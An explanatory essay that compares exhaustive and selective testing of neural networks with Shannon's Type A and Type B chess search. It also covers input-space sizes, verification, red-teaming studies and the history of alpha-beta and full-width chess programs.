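# Exhaustive and selective testing of neural networks, compared with Shannon's Type A and Type B chess search

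## What are Type A and Type B search, and how do they bear on testing AI?

Type A and Type B search are two ways for a machine to choose a chess move. The mathematician Claude Shannon, then at Bell Telephone Laboratories, described both in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). A Type A program examines every possible continuation of the game to a fixed depth. A Type B program examines only the continuations that a rule selects, and follows each one to a sensible stopping point. People who test AI systems can similarly try to cover every input a system might receive, or concentrate on the inputs that seem most likely to cause trouble.

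### What it means to check a neural network

A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, is a mathematical function that takes an input and returns an output. An image classifier takes the brightness values of a picture's pixels and returns a label such as "stop sign". A language model takes text and returns a probability for each word or word-fragment that could come next, and software builds a reply by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities. A network's input space is the set of all inputs it could receive. A language model's input space is far too large for anyone to test every input.

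Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* uses M(x) for the network's output on an input x, and C for a check on that output. Suppose C gives 1 when the output counts as a failure and 0 otherwise. A property is then a statement of the form "C(M(x)) = 0 for every x in the set S", and a counterexample is any x in S for which C(M(x)) = 1. The judge, which works out C, may be a person, a simple program or another AI model.

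Testing means running the network on particular inputs and checking the outputs. If the tester runs every input in S, which is called enumeration, and finds no failures, the property holds for all of S. Verification establishes this with a mathematical proof instead of running each input. *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (2017), a post on the machine-learning security blog cleverhans, explained the difference with a picture classifier. A tester tries individual points near a given image, whereas a verifier proves that the classifier assigns the same class to all points within a stated distance of it.

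Standards bodies use these words more broadly. *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats verification as any activity that checks whether a system meets its specification, whether by proof or otherwise. It describes formal verification, the narrower kind that relies on proof, as "not generally achievable" for large models. It also warns that the number of situations one might want to evaluate grows combinatorially, while time and money are limited. The terms are still unsettled. In August 2026, NIST was inviting comment through *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) on what AI testing, evaluation, validation and verification should mean.

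Red-teaming is a deliberate search for inputs that make an AI system fail. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, call it a central evaluation method, and they found 228 published exercises and methods to review, 38 manual and 190 automated. Sources disagree about who does the searching. Lin, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Against The Achilles' Heel*, a survey of the field, describe a controlled process that model developers typically run themselves. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines it as evaluation by a third party. NIST complained of this kind of inconsistency in its outline. For the comparison with chess, who does the searching matters less than the fact that somebody has to choose what to try.

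All this work should produce assurance, which the international standard quoted in Stroud's *Assurance Cases* (2026) defines as grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved. A note to that definition adds that assurance is always about a claim, and the current edition of the standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), is based on claims supported by argument and evidence. So "this model is safe" is too vague to assure, but "this model will not reveal one customer's records to another through the public chat window" may be specific enough. The glossary entry in NIST's *System Assurance* sets a much harder target, justified confidence that a system works as intended and is free of exploitable vulnerabilities. Saying that a system is free of vulnerabilities is a claim about every case, which is hard to support when the input space is large.

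### Perfect chess

Shannon thought a chess program might have no practical importance, but he hoped it would help solve other problems, such as translation, circuit design and logical deduction. Chess suited him because its rules and goal are exact and people generally agree that playing it well takes thought.

Chess involves no chance or hidden information, so game theory implies that in every position White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both sides can force at least a draw. Shannon likened this to an existence theorem. It shows that every position has a true value, but nobody had a practical way to find it.

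In principle, a machine could choose a chess move by listing every legal move from the current position, then every reply, then every reply to that, until each line ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Every line does end, because the game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The machine would then work backward from the endings to find which result each side can force. Shannon assumed about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so one move by White and one by Black give roughly 30 × 30, or about 10<sup>3</sup>, possibilities. A typical game lasts about 40 moves a side, which makes (10<sup>3</sup>)<sup>40</sup> = 10<sup>120</sup> variations from the opening position. A machine that examined one variation per microsecond would need over 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move.

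The figure of 10<sup>90</sup> years is a very loose lower bound, because 10<sup>120</sup> microseconds is about 3 × 10<sup>106</sup> years. The discrepancy doesn't affect the argument. Hsu (2025), in *Computer Chess Programming as told by C.E. Shannon in the year 1950*, estimates that a large modern computer runs about 10<sup>8</sup> times faster than Shannon's imagined machine. At that speed, the calculation would still take about 10<sup>98</sup> years.

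Shannon's other route to perfect play was to have the machine look up the right move in a "dictionary" of every possible position. He put the number of entries at 64!/(32!(8!)<sup>2</sup>(2!)<sup>6</sup>), or roughly 10<sup>43</sup>. Hsu points out that the formula counts only arrangements with all 32 pieces still on the board, includes some that could never arise in play, and ignores promoted pawns. The figure is still adequate as an order-of-magnitude estimate for a dictionary that would be impossible to build.

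Some things can be proved about a game as large as chess without playing out every line. Shannon's paper gives an example in which one rule is changed so that a player may pass instead of moving. White can then always get at least a draw. If White has a winning first move, White plays it. If not, White passes, and Black faces the mirror image of the position White just had. White had no winning move there, so Black has none either and can hope for a draw at best. This short argument covers more games than anyone could ever play out, but it relies on a symmetry and fails under the real rules, which forbid passing. The size of a space determines how much work it takes to enumerate, but whether a proof exists depends on structure, and Shannon knew of no structure in ordinary chess that would allow such a proof.

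Shannon therefore gave up on perfect play and aimed for a skilful game, perhaps comparable to a good human player's. He had already noted how far apart these goals are when discussing Edgar Allan Poe, who had written about a famous chess-playing automaton. Poe inferred that the machine hid a human player, partly because it sometimes lost. He was right about the hidden player, but his reasoning was bad because it assumed that a machine that always wins is no harder to build than one that sometimes wins. The same difference between always and sometimes separates a property of a network from a good score on a test.

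### Scoring a position and looking ahead

A program that cannot play every line to the end needs some way to judge a position in the middle of a game. Shannon called this the evaluation function, f(P), where P is the position. For some games an exact one exists. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, one writes the size of each pile in binary and checks whether every column holds an even number of ones; if so, the player about to move is losing. Chess has no known formula of that kind, and Shannon doubted that it ever would. He offered an approximation, for illustration, which in condensed notation comes to:

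f(P) = 200k + 9q + 5r + 3(b + n) + p − 0.5w + 0.1m + …

The letters k, q, r, b, n and p stand for White's number of kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns minus Black's. Likewise, w is the difference in weak pawns (doubled, backward or isolated), and m is the difference in mobility, the number of legal moves. If White has won a rook for a bishop and all else is equal, f is 5 − 3 = +2. Ten extra legal moves are worth one pawn. The king has an artificial value of 200 so that checkmate outweighs everything else.

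Shannon acknowledged that f is rough. He wrote that maxims about good positions have only "a kind of statistical validity", and that one can probably find positions that contradict any of them. The function also works only in quiet positions. When White has captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, White is briefly a queen ahead, and a score taken at that moment is meaningless.

With f in hand, the program can look ahead by a procedure now called minimax. Shannon illustrated it with a small tree. White has three possible moves, and Black has three possible replies to each, which gives nine resulting positions. The program scores all nine with f, where high numbers favour White. Black will choose the reply with the lowest score, so each of White's moves is worth only the minimum of its three replies. In Shannon's example the three minima are +1, −7 and −6. White takes the largest,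 +1, and plays that move. In symbols, if M<sub>i</sub> is White's move and M<sub>ij</sub> is Black's reply, White maximises over i the quantity

min<sub>j</sub> f(M<sub>ij</sub>M<sub>i</sub>P).

Looking two moves ahead for each side means alternating again: max, min, max, min, in that order, because the players choose in that order.

Because the value of a branch is the minimum of the scores of its replies, skipping even one reply can make the program choose the wrong move. Take the branch worth −7, and suppose that the other two replies on it both score +3. A program that overlooked the bad reply would value the branch at +3 and prefer it to the sound move at +1, leaving itself open to the −7 reply, even though it had scored the other eight of the nine positions correctly. A claim about what an opponent cannot do covers every reply, just as a property of a network covers every input in a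 set, so a single unchecked case can be the one that makes the claim false.

### Type A

Shannon's type A strategy considers all variations out to a fixed number of moves, then chooses a move by minimax. He sketched a program for it with one routine to make a move, six to list possible moves (one for each kind of piece), one to assemble the full list of legal moves, one to compute the evaluation function f, and a master program to do the maximising and minimising. He estimated that about 3,000 bits of working memory would be enough for a search three moves deep.

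Shannon predicted that a Type A machine would be both slow and weak. With about 30 legal moves per turn, looking ahead three moves for each side means evaluating 30<sup>6</sup>, or about 7 × 10<sup>8</sup>, positions, which Shannon rounded to 10<sup>9</sup>. At one microsecond per evaluation, a speed he called very optimistic, the machine would take more than 16 minutes per move and about 10 hours for its half of a 40-move game.

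A Type A program is weak because it searches only three moves deep and because it stops at that arbitrary depth whatever is happening on the board, even with a king in check or a queen exchange half finished. Many of its billion scores therefore come from positions where f is meaningless. The program checks every continuation of three moves but gets no information about the fourth, which may contain a fatal reply. Any exhaustive check of a network on a restricted set of inputs likewise gives no information about inputs outside that set.

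People play differently. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed typical positions to chess masters and asked them to choose a move while describing their analysis aloud. In one experiment, Shannon reports, the master examined sixteen variations and considered 44 positions in total. The shortest variation was a single Black move, and the longest ran to nine moves, five by Black and four by White.

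The ratio of forty-four to a billion comes from one master in one position, and a spoken account may leave out what the player notices but doesn't say. Shannon used the comparison to show how selective strong players are, but it does not show that they select reliably.

### Type B

From these observations Shannon drew two improvements, and a strategy that has both is type B.

The first concerns where to stop searching. Shannon defined a function g(P) that equals 1 while a position is unsettled and 0 once it is quiet. In his admittedly crude version, g is 1 if an enemy piece of lower value attacks a piece, if more pieces attack a piece than defend it, or if a check is available on a square that the opponent controls. The program follows each variation until g reaches 0, but it always looks at least two moves ahead and never more than, say, ten.

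The second concerns which moves to explore. A function h(P,M) decides this for each move M in position P. Shannon gave high values to forceful moves (checks, captures, attacks on major pieces), because they leave the opponent few replies and so are quick to calculate. Defensive moves get medium values, and moves with no particular point get low ones. The value a move needs to be explored rises as the search goes deeper, so the program considers all of its own first moves, then only the more forceful replies, then fewer and fewer moves.

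By itself, g makes a search longer, because the search cannot stop in the middle of an exchange. The function h makes it much shorter. If a program kept five moves at every turn instead of thirty, six turns would produce 5<sup>6</sup> = 15,625 positions instead of 729 million. Shannon wrote that "a little selection goes a long way". But h is also risky, because it drops moves that a rule of thumb rates as unpromising, without proof that they cannot matter. Later programmers call this forward pruning.

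Shannon expected a Type B machine to play a fairly strong game at about human speed. This forecast was theoretical, and later history supports it less than one might guess. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Type B Strategy*, most early programs were Type B, but brute-force programs ended their dominance in the 1970s. Shannon also argued that because computers are fast and accurate but poor at recognition, they should rely on brute calculation more than people do, rather than imitate a master.

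Three remarks in the paper, none of them central to it, bear directly on testing.

Shannon warned that the screening function h must not throw out moves that "merely look bad at first sight". His example is a move that leaves a piece where the opponent can capture it. A beginner's rule would reject such moves, but they are often very strong because the capture turns out to be unsafe. Shannon also adapted the joke told to beginners, "always give check, it may be mate". That is poor advice, but he considered "always investigate a check" sound. A rule built on ordinary experience will miss winning moves that look foolish, and a red-teamer who tries only plausible attacks will likewise miss implausible ones that work.

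Shannon also noted that a machine of the kind he describes always makes the same move in the same position, so an opponent who finds one winning line can play it again and win every time. His remedy was to have the machine choose at random among moves of nearly equal value and vary its openings. A trained network that runs with fixed settings has the same weakness, because anyone who discovers a failing input can reuse it or share it. Chat systems usually draw their replies at random, so a failing input may not fail every time, but an attacker can try it again. The share of inputs on which a network fails may therefore be a poor guide to how often it fails in use, since even one failing input in a trillion can be used repeatedly once someone finds it.

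In a footnote, Shannon considered a program that picks legal moves at random. It plays unbelievably badly, and he could generally checkmate it in four or five moves. Yet he put its chance of beating Mikhail Botvinnik, then the world champion, at about 10<sup>−75</sup>. Sequences of moves that beat Botvinnik therefore exist, but random play would never find one in practice. At one game per microsecond, the average wait would be about 3 × 10<sup>61</sup> years. Random tests of a neural network can likewise keep passing while a counterexample exists.

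### From chess to testing

Shannon drew his distinction for chess, and applying it to AI testing is a later reading of his paper. Recent chess scholarship still uses the two types in their original sense. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of research on human and machine chess, presents them as uniform and selective ways of investigating continuations. In work on AI testing, Lin and colleagues come closest to making the connection. They describe attacks on language models as a search through the space of possible prompts, and they break automated red-teaming into a state space, a search goal and a search operation. This framework describes search in general, so it also fits a chess program.

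In AI testing, h corresponds to whatever steers the tester toward some inputs and away from others, often a page of instructions. Feffer and colleagues rewrote five real sets of red-teaming instructions into 45 versions, gave each version to the same attacking model, and launched 22,500 attacks against five target models. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they spelled out definitions of harm. The researchers concluded that instructions implicitly limit which harms an exercise can find. Shannon had the same worry about screening chess moves. Because the attacker was always an AI model, the sizes of these effects may not carry over to human teams.

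The judge, which decides whether an attack worked, corresponds to f. Some of the studies that Lin and colleagues surveyed search the reply for stock phrases such as "I am sorry", while others use a language model as the judge. A reply can open with an apology and still give the dangerous answer, so the choice of judge can change the number of failures counted even when the network stays the same.

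The comparison is also weakest here. In chess, f estimates an outcome defined by the rules, so if the score is wrong, a deeper search will eventually correct it by reaching checkmate or a draw. Some properties of networks are similarly definite, such as whether a classifier keeps the same label when a picture changes slightly. But no final position settles whether a paragraph of medical advice is harmful, and even a tester with unlimited computing time would need someone to decide what counts as harmful.

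A chess program and a red-teamer also have different aims. The program has to find a good move by weighing its own options against the opponent's, while the red-teamer needs only one input on which the network fails. The red-teamer's task corresponds to Black's in Shannon's tree, which is to find the reply that refutes White's move.

| Shannon's chess program | Testing a neural network | Where they differ |
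|---|---|---|
| A continuation (a sequence of moves and replies) | An input, which may be a whole conversation | Chess offers about 30 choices a turn; a text prompt offers vastly more |
| Type A: every continuation to a fixed depth | Enumeration: every input in a stated set | Type A leaves out later moves; enumeration leaves out inputs beyond the set |
| h(P,M): is this move worth exploring? | The tester's choice of what to try | h is an explicit formula; a tester's choice may rest on instructions, habit or a trained model |
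| g(P): is the position quiet enough to score? | The decision to end one line of attack | g waits for the position to settle; a tester often stops because the budget has run out |
| f(P): how good is this position? | The judge's verdict on the output | Checkmate can correct f; a verdict on harm may have nothing to correct it |

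## How many inputs would an exhaustive test have to cover?

An input usually has several parts, such as the pixels of a picture or the words of a prompt. If there are n parts and each can take b values, there are b<sup>n</sup> possible inputs. Because n is the exponent, adding parts increases the count much faster than adding possible values for each part. Chess variations multiply in the same way.

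### Functions small enough to test completely

A function of one 32-bit number has 2<sup>32</sup> inputs, or about 4.3 billion, since each bit is either 0 or 1. A computer can try them all. The source code of the programming language Rust includes a test that tries every 32-bit pattern, which takes about an hour according to a comment in the code.

Gladman, Innocente and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single, Double, Double Extended, and Quadruple Precision*, tested functions such as sine, logarithm and square root in thirteen mathematical libraries, which are collections of ready-made code that other programs use. They ran each one-input function on all 2<sup>32</sup> − 2<sup>24</sup> ordinary values (excluding infinities and error codes) and compared the answers with a more precise calculation. Every library's square root was correctly rounded on every input.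 No untested value could overturn this result, but it does depend on the machine, because the same library can give different answers on different processors.

A function of two 32-bit numbers has up to 2<sup>64</sup> input pairs, about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>. Gladman and colleagues could not test them all with academic resources, so they searched selectively. Their program splits the range of inputs, tries a million or more random values in each part, keeps the 20 or so parts with the largest errors, and splits those again. This is effectively a Type B search, and it can miss the largest error. The errors reported for two-input functions are therefore only the largest known, while those for one-input functions are the true maximums.

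It is now feasible to cover every input of some functions of one 64-bit number, which also have up to 2<sup>64</sup> inputs, though in 2025 the same team considered them out of reach too. In *Computing hard-to-round cases of sin, cos, tan in double precision*, Lefèvre, Ly and Zimmermann looked for the inputs on which a sine function is most likely to go wrong. A computer has to round the true sine to a number it can store, and when the true value lies almost exactly on the boundary between two roundings, a tiny error can make it round the wrong way. Earlier work had covered the smaller numbers, which left 1,014 ranges of 2<sup>52</sup> numbers each, or about 4.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> in total. The search took less than two weeks on up to 16 large machines.

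Calculating each sine to high precision would have taken around 12,000 processor cycles per number. The researchers instead grouped the numbers into sequences along which the sine changes slowly, replaced the sine on each sequence with a cubic polynomial, and proved a limit on the resulting error. Stepping from one number to the next then took three additions and a comparison, and only numbers that came very close to a boundary needed the full calculation. The proven error limit let this brute-force search skip that calculation for all the others.

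They then tried the hard cases on existing code. One unofficial copy of MathLib, a library claimed to round correctly, failed on two inputs to its sine function, a number and its negative. A randomly chosen input would have about a one in 10<sup>19</sup> chance of being one of those two.

### From aircraft sensors to a small picture

Neural networks take more computation per input than a sine does, and most have many more possible inputs. The networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, are among the smallest that matter for safety. Its designers had a two-gigabyte table of advice, too big to carry on board, and compressed it into 45 networks. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the two speeds) and scores five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to "strong right".

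Five 32-bit numbers have 2<sup>160</sup> combinations, or about 1.5 × 10<sup>48</sup>. At a billion tests a second, testing them all would take about 5 × 10<sup>31</sup> years. This is an upper limit, since many bit patterns stand for speeds or distances that no aircraft will ever report. But keeping only one value in a thousand for each input would still leave about 10<sup>33</sup> combinations.

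Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, got around this by changing the system. They put a rounding step in front of the network, so that every sensor reading moves to the nearest point on a fixed grid before the network receives it. The grid has 32 distances, 41 directions, 41 headings and four values for each speed, and

32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672.

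One processor core ran their larger network on all 860,672 points in 0.866 seconds. Because the network can never receive anything else, this checks any property of its advisories for every possible reading. The price is a coarser controller, which gives identical advice for all readings that round to the same point. Jia and Rinard consider that acceptable because earlier simulations found that advice read from the nearest table entry avoids collisions effectively. They recommend the method only where the rounded system is accurate enough and the grid is small enough to enumerate. (Other researchers have proved properties of the aircraft networks without rounding the inputs.)

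Rounding helps much less with pictures. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 pixels with 256 possible brightness levels each, so there are 256<sup>784</sup>, or about 10<sup>1888</sup>, possible images. Rounding every pixel to pure black or pure white still leaves 2<sup>784</sup>, or about 10<sup>236</sup>, because it reduces b from 256 to 2 but leaves n at 784.

Enumerating only the images close to one picture is also infeasible. Suppose a tester wants to know only whether a classifier keeps its label when each pixel changes by at most one brightness level. Each of the 784 pixels then has three options, or two if it is already fully black or fully white, so the picture has between 2<sup>784</sup> (about 10<sup>236</sup>) and 3<sup>784</sup> (about 10<sup>374</sup>) variants, all of which would look the same to a person.

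### Text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000, or 10<sup>5</sup>, there are (10<sup>5</sup>)<sup>24</sup> = 10<sup>120</sup> possible prompts of 24 tokens, a length of only a sentence or two. This equals Shannon's count of chess variations.

Counting token sequences slightly overstates the number of possible texts, because different sequences can spell the same text. Counting characters avoids this problem and gives a similar answer. With the 95 printable characters of a standard English keyboard, a message of 61 characters has more than 10<sup>120</sup> possibilities.

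Current models have larger vocabularies and accept far longer inputs. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens (163,840 in the configuration file, according to SemiAnalysis) and a context window, or maximum input length, of 1,048,576 tokens. The number of full-length inputs is 163,840<sup>1,048,576</sup>, which has about 5.5 million digits. This count excludes images and video, which Kimi K3 also accepts. A window of a million tokens is no longer unusual, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists the same size for a model released in September 2026. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million would be around 2,500 pages.

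| What the tester enumerates | Number of inputs | Time at a billion tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| One 32-bit number | 4.3 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 4.3 seconds |
| Two 32-bit numbers, or one 64-bit number | 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 585 years |
| Five 32-bit numbers (aircraft network) | 1.5 × 10<sup>48</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>31</sup> years |
| 24 tokens, vocabulary of 100,000 | 10<sup>120</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>103</sup> years |
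| 28 × 28 greyscale picture | 10<sup>1888</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>1871</sup> years |

A billion tests a second is a generous rate for a neural network, since Jia and Rinard's larger network processed about a million inputs a second on one core. But it is slow for simple arithmetic. The sine search tested about 3 × 10<sup>11</sup> numbers a second on each machine, so it took days rather than the centuries given in the table.

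### The limit set by physics

Could a much faster computer test every 24-token prompt, as a fast one tested every input to the sine? In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Seth Lloyd estimated that all the matter in the universe can have performed at most 10<sup>120</sup> elementary operations, such as flipping one bit, since the big bang.

The estimate starts from a theorem in quantum mechanics that limits how fast a physical system can change from one distinct state to another. A system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. Lloyd takes the density of matter ρ, multiplies by c<sup>2</sup> to turn it into energy, and multiplies again by the volume that light could have crossed in the universe's lifetime t, roughly c<sup>3</sup>t<sup>3</sup>. Dividing by ħ gives operations per second, and multiplying by t gives the total:

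number of operations ≈ ρc<sup>5</sup>t<sup>4</sup>/ħ ≈ 10<sup>120</sup>.

Lloyd ignores factors of 2 and π, so the exponent is approximate. The bound also applies only to the past and grows as the universe ages. Its match with Shannon's number is a coincidence.

Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, according to Moonshot AI, so reading a single token takes at least 10<sup>11</sup> operations. Dividing Lloyd's total by that leaves 10<sup>109</sup> tokens for the whole history of the universe, which lowers the longest prompt length that could be tested exhaustively only from about 24 tokens to about 21. Faster hardware hardly raises this limit, because a computer 100,000 times as fast can cover prompts only one token longer. Lloyd put the work of every computer built up to 2001 at no more than about 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> operations, which would allow only about 20 operations for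 each possible six-token prompt.

### Conversations, tools and chance

A tester who tries only short prompts leaves out most of what a deployed model receives. At each turn of a conversation, the model's input is everything so far, including its own earlier replies. If a user could send only 30 different messages, five turns would still allow 30<sup>5</sup>, or 24.3 million, sequences of messages. If the model could also give any of ten replies to each of the first four messages, there would be 243 billion possible conversations. A test that stops after one message covers none of these conversations, although the count of full-length inputs already includes them.

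Similarly, an advisory changes where the aircraft fly, which changes the next input, so correct advice at one moment doesn't show that the encounter will end safely. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analyzed whole encounters by rounding the state of the two aircraft and working backward from the unsafe states, which reduced the number of cases to check. Language models have no comparably short list of bad outcomes to work backward from.

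Tools such as web search remove the tester's control over the input. A company can restrict its customers to a menu of 50 questions and test all 50. But if the model looks up a web page to answer them, the input includes text that neither the company nor the customer wrote. There are 10<sup>2000</sup> possible pages of 400 tokens, and a page's owner can change it after the test.

Random sampling makes exhaustive testing even harder, because a single run no longer shows every reply the model might give to an input. Developers often offer a setting called temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most probable token, but testers can't always set the temperature that low. AWS's documentation page *Claude Fable 5* says that the model's temperature must be 1.0 or left unset. An exhaustive test would then have to cover every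 possible reply to every prompt, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are up to 10<sup>500</sup> replies of 100 tokens.

### Counting only plausible text

Nearly all of these 24-token inputs are gibberish, so one might hope that the sensible ones are few enough to test.

The year after his chess paper appeared, Shannon published a way to estimate how many there are. For *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, he asked people to guess a text letter by letter. In one trial, the subject got 79 of 102 characters right on the first guess. In a larger experiment, with samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson, a subject who knew the preceding 100 letters got the next one right on the first guess 80 times out of 100. Letters that a reader can guess carry little information. Shannon measured information by entropy, the average number of binary digits per letter in the most efficient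 encoding. If all 26 letters were equally likely and independent, the entropy would be log<sub>2</sub> 26 = 4.7 bits per letter. Allowing for letter frequencies lowers it to 4.14, and allowing for patterns that stretch over 100 letters lowers it to about one.

At one bit per letter, a text of 400 letters (about 90 words) takes about 400 bits to encode, so there are roughly 2<sup>400</sup> texts of that length that people might plausibly write, or about 10<sup>120</sup> once again. There are 26<sup>400</sup> possible strings of 400 letters, or about 10<sup>566</sup>. Excluding gibberish leaves only about one in 10<sup>446</sup> of these strings, which is still more texts than anyone could test.

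The figure of one bit per letter is rough. Shannon warned that such estimates become erratic over long stretches of text, and that taking account of whole paragraphs and chapters might lower the figure further. Newspapers, scientific writing and poetry were generally harder to guess than ordinary literary prose, which suggests a higher figure for them. An error in the estimate changes little, because if the true figure were half a bit, 800 letters would give the same total.

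Many plausible texts are paraphrases of one another, so a better version of the objection is that testing one from each group would be enough. That is true only if the network treats the whole group alike, which is a claim about every text in the group. MathLib's sine is a reason for caution because it passed on other hard inputs but failed on one isolated number and its negative.

Shannon's estimate covers the kind of text people tend to write, but an attacker can type or paste anything into a chat box, including gibberish. Even if a filter blocked all gibberish, about 10<sup>120</sup> plausible texts of 400 letters would remain.

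These counts rule out enumeration for anything much larger than the rounded aircraft network, but a proof may still be possible, as it was for Shannon's version of chess with passing. Many picture classifiers finish by turning their raw scores into positive numbers and dividing each by the total, so the results add up to 1, apart from rounding error, for every one of the 10<sup>1888</sup> small greyscale pictures. One can prove this without running the network on any of them, and the proof would be no longer for a picture with a million pixels. More useful properties, such as keeping the same label when a picture changes slightly, are harder to prove.

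## Which kind of search won in chess, and why?

Neither of Shannon's strategies won outright. Most early chess programs were Type B. In the 1970s full-width programs, which consider every legal move in a position as Type A does, overtook them and stayed ahead until about 1990. Since then the strongest programs have combined the two strategies. Full-width search was at first too slow to compete, since by Shannon's figures a search of three moves for each side would have taken 16 minutes. It became competitive because computers got much faster and programmers adopted alpha-beta, a procedure that reaches the same answer as a Type A search while skipping most of the positions.

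### Alpha-beta

In Shannon's small tree, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. The lowest scores on the three branches are +1, −7 and −6. Suppose the program has scored every reply to the first move, so White is sure of at least +1. The first reply it scores to the second move is −7, so Black can hold White to −7 or worse on that branch. White will prefer the first move whatever the other two replies score, so the program can skip them. Any score below +1 would have let it do so. If the program also scores the −6 reply first on the third branch, it will choose the same move after scoring five positions instead of nine.

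Sound pruning means skipping cases after proving that they can't change the answer. In a deeper tree, the program tracks two numbers. Alpha is the best score the player to move is already sure of, and beta is the score the opponent can already hold that player to. Once the search shows that a position's value lies outside these bounds, the program stops searching below it. *Computer Chess and Search* (Marsland, 1991) traces the idea to the computer scientist John McCarthy and his group at MIT.

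How much work alpha-beta saves depends on the order in which the program looks at moves. If the −7 reply comes last on its branch, the program may have to score the whole branch. In the best case it always tries the best move first. With b legal moves in every position and a search d half-moves deep (a half-move, or ply, is one move by one player), the number of final positions it must score is then

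b<sup>d/2</sup> + b<sup>d/2</sup> − 1

when d is even. When d is odd, one exponent rounds up and the other rounds down.

The formula has two large terms because the program has to prove two things about the value it reports. To prove that White can get at least that much, it needs one good move for White at each turn but every possible reply by Black. Only Black's turns multiply the count, each by b, which gives b<sup>d/2</sup> positions. To prove that White can get no more, the program needs every move by White but only one good reply by Black, which gives b<sup>d/2</sup> again. Both counts include the position reached when both sides play their best moves, so the formula subtracts 1. For Shannon's tree, the total is 3 + 3 − 1 = 5.

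If each turn offers 30 moves, a plain Type A search six half-moves deep scores 30<sup>6</sup>, or about 7.3 × 10<sup>8</sup>, positions. Alpha-beta at its best scores 27,000 + 27,000 − 1 = 53,999 and gives the same answer. At one microsecond per position, that cuts the time from 12 minutes to about a twentieth of a second. A Type B program that kept only five moves at every turn would score 15,625 positions. It would be only about three and a half times faster than alpha-beta, and it might discard the best move.

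No real program reaches 53,999, because a program that could always pick out the best move in advance would not need to search. Programmers get closer by sorting the moves with rules of thumb, several of which Marsland describes. A program may try captures first, starting with those that take the most valuable piece, because a capture often refutes a bad move. It may try moves that have refuted other lines. It may also search one half-move deep, then two, then three, starting each round with the best line from the round before. Early experimenters were surprised that searching in rounds often took less time than going straight to the full depth.

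These sorting rules rely on the same kind of chess judgement as Shannon's screening function h, but they order moves instead of discarding them. If a rule puts the best move last, the program still finds it, but takes longer.

Alpha-beta shares the other weaknesses of Type A. Its answer is exact only for the chosen depth and evaluation function. Marsland gives an example in which Black is about to lose a queen to a bishop. Black can delay the loss by blocking the bishop with four pawns, one after another, each of which the bishop takes. This uses up eight half-moves, so a program that searches eight half-moves ahead may score the line as a loss of only four pawns, even though Black will lose the queen as well. Programmers call this the horizon effect.

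### The early selective programs

Alex Bernstein's chess program of the late 1950s ran on an IBM 704. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, it considered the seven most plausible moves in each position, looked four half-moves ahead and took around eight minutes to choose a move. The Computer History Museum's catalogue entry for the short film *Alex Bernstein plays computer chess on the IBM 704* (1958) gives 2,800 positions in that time, which is exactly the total for seven moves at each of four levels (7 + 49 + 343 + 2,401). With 30 legal moves a turn, a full-width search to the same depth would have ended in 810,000 positions instead of 2,401.

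Later programs considered fewer moves the further ahead they looked, and the Chessprogramming wiki lists their limits. The Kotok-McCarthy program, written by students at MIT, considered four moves at the first turn, three at the second, two at the third and fourth, and one at each of the next four. It therefore searched at most 48 lines, each eight half-moves long. In the mid-1960s the program lost a match to one from the Institute for Theoretical and Experimental Physics in Moscow. Mac Hack, also from MIT, had much wider limits of 15, 15, 9, 9 and 7. Marsland rates it above every earlier program and most casual players, but it also had a better evaluation function and a memory for positions it had already searched, so the wider limits may not fully explain its strength.

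Selective programs were good enough to win tournaments. Northwestern University's program Chess won the first three North American computer championships, from 1970 to 1972, by exploring only the moves it rated best. But its main developers, David Slate and Larry Atkin, were unhappy with it. In a passage that the Chessprogramming wiki's *Chess (Program)* reproduces, they recalled expecting their luck to run out in a series of humiliating blunders. The program used one crude evaluation function both to score the final positions and to choose which moves to explore, so a strong move that the function underrated would never get the deeper search that might have corrected the mistake.

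Small risks of discarding a necessary move add up. Suppose a screening rule keeps the necessary move 95 times out of 100, and a winning combination depends on four such moves. If the errors are independent, the program will keep the whole combination only 0.95<sup>4</sup>, or about 81%, of the time. Marsland quotes Slate and Atkin's warning that losing a key move is worst near the start of the search, because the program also loses everything that follows from that move.

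### The full-width programs take over

In 1973 Slate and Atkin rewrote their program and, in their words, "dumped selective searching in favor of full-width searching". The new version, Chess 4.0, won that year's North American championship within months and with little tuning. Slate and Atkin were following the example of Tech, an earlier program by James Gillogly that searched every move and used little chess knowledge.

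David-Tabibi and Netanyahu (2008), in *Verified Null-Move Pruning*, date the turning point to when full-width programs like Tech and Chess 4.x reached depths of five half-moves or more. Selective programs then frequently lost to these full-width programs because of tactical mistakes. A full-width program that looks five half-moves ahead considers every trap within that depth, while a selective program may look further along the lines it selects and still miss a trap three half-moves away.

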